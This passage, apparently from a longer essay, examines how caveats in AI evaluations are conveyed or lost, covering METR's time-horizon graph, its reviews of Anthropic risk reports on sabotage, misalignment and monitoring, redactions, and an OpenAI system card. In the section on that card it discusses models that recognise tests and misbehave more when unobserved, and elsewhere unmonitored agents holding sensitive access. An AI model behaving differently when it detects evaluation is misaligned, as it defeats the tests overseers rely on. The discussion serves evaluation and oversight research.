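Kwa had told MIT Technology Review that hype about AI would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. Thompson's opening fits that prediction, but Lee's article doesn't. Some of the simplifying also happened before journalists wrote about the work. Witkin quotes a summary in which METR proposed measuring AI by the "length of tasks AI agents can complete", without saying that they complete them only half the time. The research group Epoch AI also describes the measure as the longest task a model can complete on its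 page *METR Time Horizons*, then gives the full method. The trials of caveats in press releases suggest that journalists keep a qualification more often when it is part of the main claim. METR could have tested that easily by adding "half the time" to the summary.

Omitting the interval misleads readers less about the trend than about a single model. By Lee's numbers, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it was 66 hours. Kwa therefore considers the slope of the trend more important than any model's exact position on it.

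The slope still depends on which years one includes. Kwa puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, while Thompson gives three to four months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and nearly 11-fold if it doubles every three and a half. Forecasts add further assumptions. According to Kwa, an AI Futures Project model includes a setting for how much growth will speed up, which can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

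METR has since put some of its caveats where readers of the graph will see them. In May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". It also corrects common misreadings on the page, starting with the idea that a time horizon is how long an AI can act on its own. METR doesn't say in the notice which direction the error is likely to go. Lee explains that the true horizon could be much longer than the estimate, because once a model solves the hardest tasks, the results put no upper limit on its ability. METR does say that the human times are probably too long, because the people it hired lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the work as a job.

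### Uncertainty outside the interval

Readers who take the interval seriously can still be too confident, because it leaves out some sources of error. Witkin points out that METR treats the times people took as known when it calculates the interval, even though it had only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people from its staff's professional networks. METR also paid them by the hour and offered bonuses for speed, which Witkin considers too uncertain to make most of them hurry. When METR compared people like these with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

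Much of Witkin's evidence comes from METR's own papers, including the comparison with its engineers, which was in an appendix. The disclosure helped a hostile expert attack the result but probably did little for the people who reposted the graph.

METR argues that the trend would hold even if the human times were off by a factor of ten. With a doubling every seven months, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by about 23 months. Witkin replies that the error may not be the same for all tasks. Specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the real trend is slower.

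This is a fair objection, but the effect on the long-run trend is probably modest. Kwa notes that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks fivefold relative to the shortest, it counted about 2.3 doublings too many, and a seven-month doubling time should be about eight and a half months. This error would matter far more for claims that progress sped up in 2025, because those depend on the long tasks. Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times.

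*How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes people for drawing conclusions about matters as large as US-China competition from just 14 samples. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. METR still gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the whole curve.

Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph, which goes too far. As one reader commented under the article, the graph clearly contains some signal, so it should change people's views at least a little. Witkin seems to have discounted the evidence almost completely because of its many real flaws, which is the opposite mistake from reposting the graph without the interval.

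### METR reads Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reads other organizations' caveats. It used its own estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon as evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's sabotage risk (METR, 2026). In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

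The reason for a low rating affects how long it will last. For example, a model with a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe poses an overall risk of 0.1%. A model with a 0.2% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance of having the ability poses the same risk. If later versions of both would have a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if misaligned, the risk rises to 5% for the first model and stays at 0.1% for the second. METR had a situation closer to the first in mind, but a reader told only that it agreed with "low" wouldn't know that.

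Anthropic's numbered claims deal with abilities, hidden misalignment and safeguards separately, which helped expert reviewers. An expert could accept the claim about abilities and doubt the others, which is roughly what METR did. METR would have had much less to disagree with if Anthropic had given only a rating and a paragraph of caveats.

METR based its judgement partly on material that the public couldn't see. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who gave every published caveat its proper weight would still have been too confident. METR also doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

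The reviewers worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review but redacted nothing. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not change the conclusions.

Evidence missing from a report can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered AI automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report, but evidence from elsewhere persuaded it to agree. A public reader who noticed the weak argument and knew nothing else could reasonably have ended up too worried.

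At least some readers seem to have received a fairly accurate account of the October review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covered it under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is short enough to repeat and includes both the agreement and the criticism, though it leaves out METR's reason for agreeing.

### A conclusion without its evidence

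METR had much better access by November but could publish much less of what it found. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

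The public wording may well have been accurate, but it left out the uncertainty. Someone who read "not yet" was unlikely to guess that the margin was 0.03 on one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

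METR then estimated the speed-up itself, and most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa also reports that the team wasn't unanimous and wouldn't have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As with the time-horizon graph, this interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

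A more quotable figure came from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it measures something different, since people can finish their own tasks faster while experiments still wait for computing time. Brinsa explains the distinction, but a headline writer could easily miss it.

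METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where evidence is missing, but it doesn't help them judge what was withheld. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

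Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a real concern if one fears a race. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The two positions are hard to reconcile because the evidence that best shows how fast AI is speeding up research may also show how to speed it up.

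The number of redactions is a poor guide to a review's quality. METR's October review had none and drew on a single document, while the heavily redacted November assessment drew on internal measurements and interviews. An evaluator with more access sees more information that a company may want to hide. METR has not always objected to redactions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

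### Using an evaluator's candour against it

Readers who have to rely on an evaluator's judgement have more reason to ask whether it is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and answers its title question "No." Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. The article also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

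Here a disclosed conflict of interest clearly affected a reader, though it is harder to say whether the effect was the right size. On its list of evaluations, METR states that it takes no payment for this work, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Five weeks after Gyges's article, METR published the review in which it called Anthropic's report far from adequate. METR's ties to Anthropic evidently didn't prevent blunt criticism, but METR still agreed with Anthropic's rating, and outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer without those ties would have done the same. The objections about staffing and authority would remain even if METR had no ties.

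### People who read system cards for others

Most people who want to know what a system card contains will read someone else's account of it, and Mowshowitz writes some of the most detailed ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the card OpenAI published in November. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz took the two results together as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them.

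A small calculation shows how that could be right. If the older model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does, and it recognises 40% of tests, its measured rate is 6.8%. If the newer model recognises 60% of tests, still misbehaves in 2% of those and gets the same measured rate, it must misbehave in 14% of the tests it doesn't recognise. The newer model would therefore behave worse in real use despite having the same score.

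OpenAI listed both facts among its highlights, and Mowshowitz made the connection between them, which a hurried reader might miss. The inference assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz also calls it "safe to assume" that future Astras will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. The disclosure doesn't go that far, and more signs of awareness in one model aren't enough to establish it.

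Commentators also decide which caveats their readers hear about. Mowshowitz skips whatever in the OpenAI card looks "exactly the way you would expect", which makes sense for regular readers, but newcomers may need those routine limits most. Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report gives separate headings to alarming items from deep inside the document, including an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A legislator who read only the executive summary might never have seen that item.

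### Late and missing disclosures

Journalists and commentators cannot report a limit that nobody has disclosed. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems, and kept nearly all of them private. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around that date, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Most people learned only in January 2025, through a discussion on LessWrong, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions.

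Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the group had made a mistake. Besiroglu said its contract had kept it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

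The funding alone is a reason for only mild caution, because a company can pay for a fair test. Access to the answers is more serious because it could affect the score directly, and readers in December couldn't allow for it. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. But the late disclosure made those explanations harder to believe.

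One complaint in June 2026 was that undisclosed limits on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 left evaluators unable to interpret the model's failures. An evaluator who doesn't know about such a limit can't tell whether a model was unable to do a task or the limit stopped it from trying. If a model fails 40 of 100 tasks, and a hidden limit might have caused any number of those failures, its success rate without the limit could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

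How much this matters depends on the reader. A customer who will use the model under the same limits can rely on the 60% figure. A regulator who worries that somebody will get around the limits, or that the company's staff use a version without them, needs the figure for the model without limits. Disclosing that a limit existed would have warned evaluators not to assume that every failure showed the model was incapable, even if the company had a security reason to withhold the details.

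### Which cases come to light

Kwa wrote about misreadings because Kwa kept seeing them. People rarely write articles about readers who understood an interval, so collections of cases like these exaggerate how often people misread results. If 50 of 1,000 readers misread a graph, and others notice half of the misreadings but only 1% of the correct readings, nearly three quarters of the noticed cases will be misreadings. Lee's article on the graph and Brinsa's on the redactions show that writers can convey the uncertainty to their readers, but both articles were about that uncertainty, and most people who cite a number are writing about something else.

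Missing disclosures, by contrast, are undercounted, because limits that developers never mention don't appear in any tally. The FrontierMath funding counts as a case only because it became public. Researchers could measure the share of misreadings fairly easily by taking a random sample of articles and official documents that cite the time-horizon graph and counting how many give the interval or mention the 50% success rate, much as Sumner and colleagues did with health news. Finding undisclosed limits would require access to what the developers left out.
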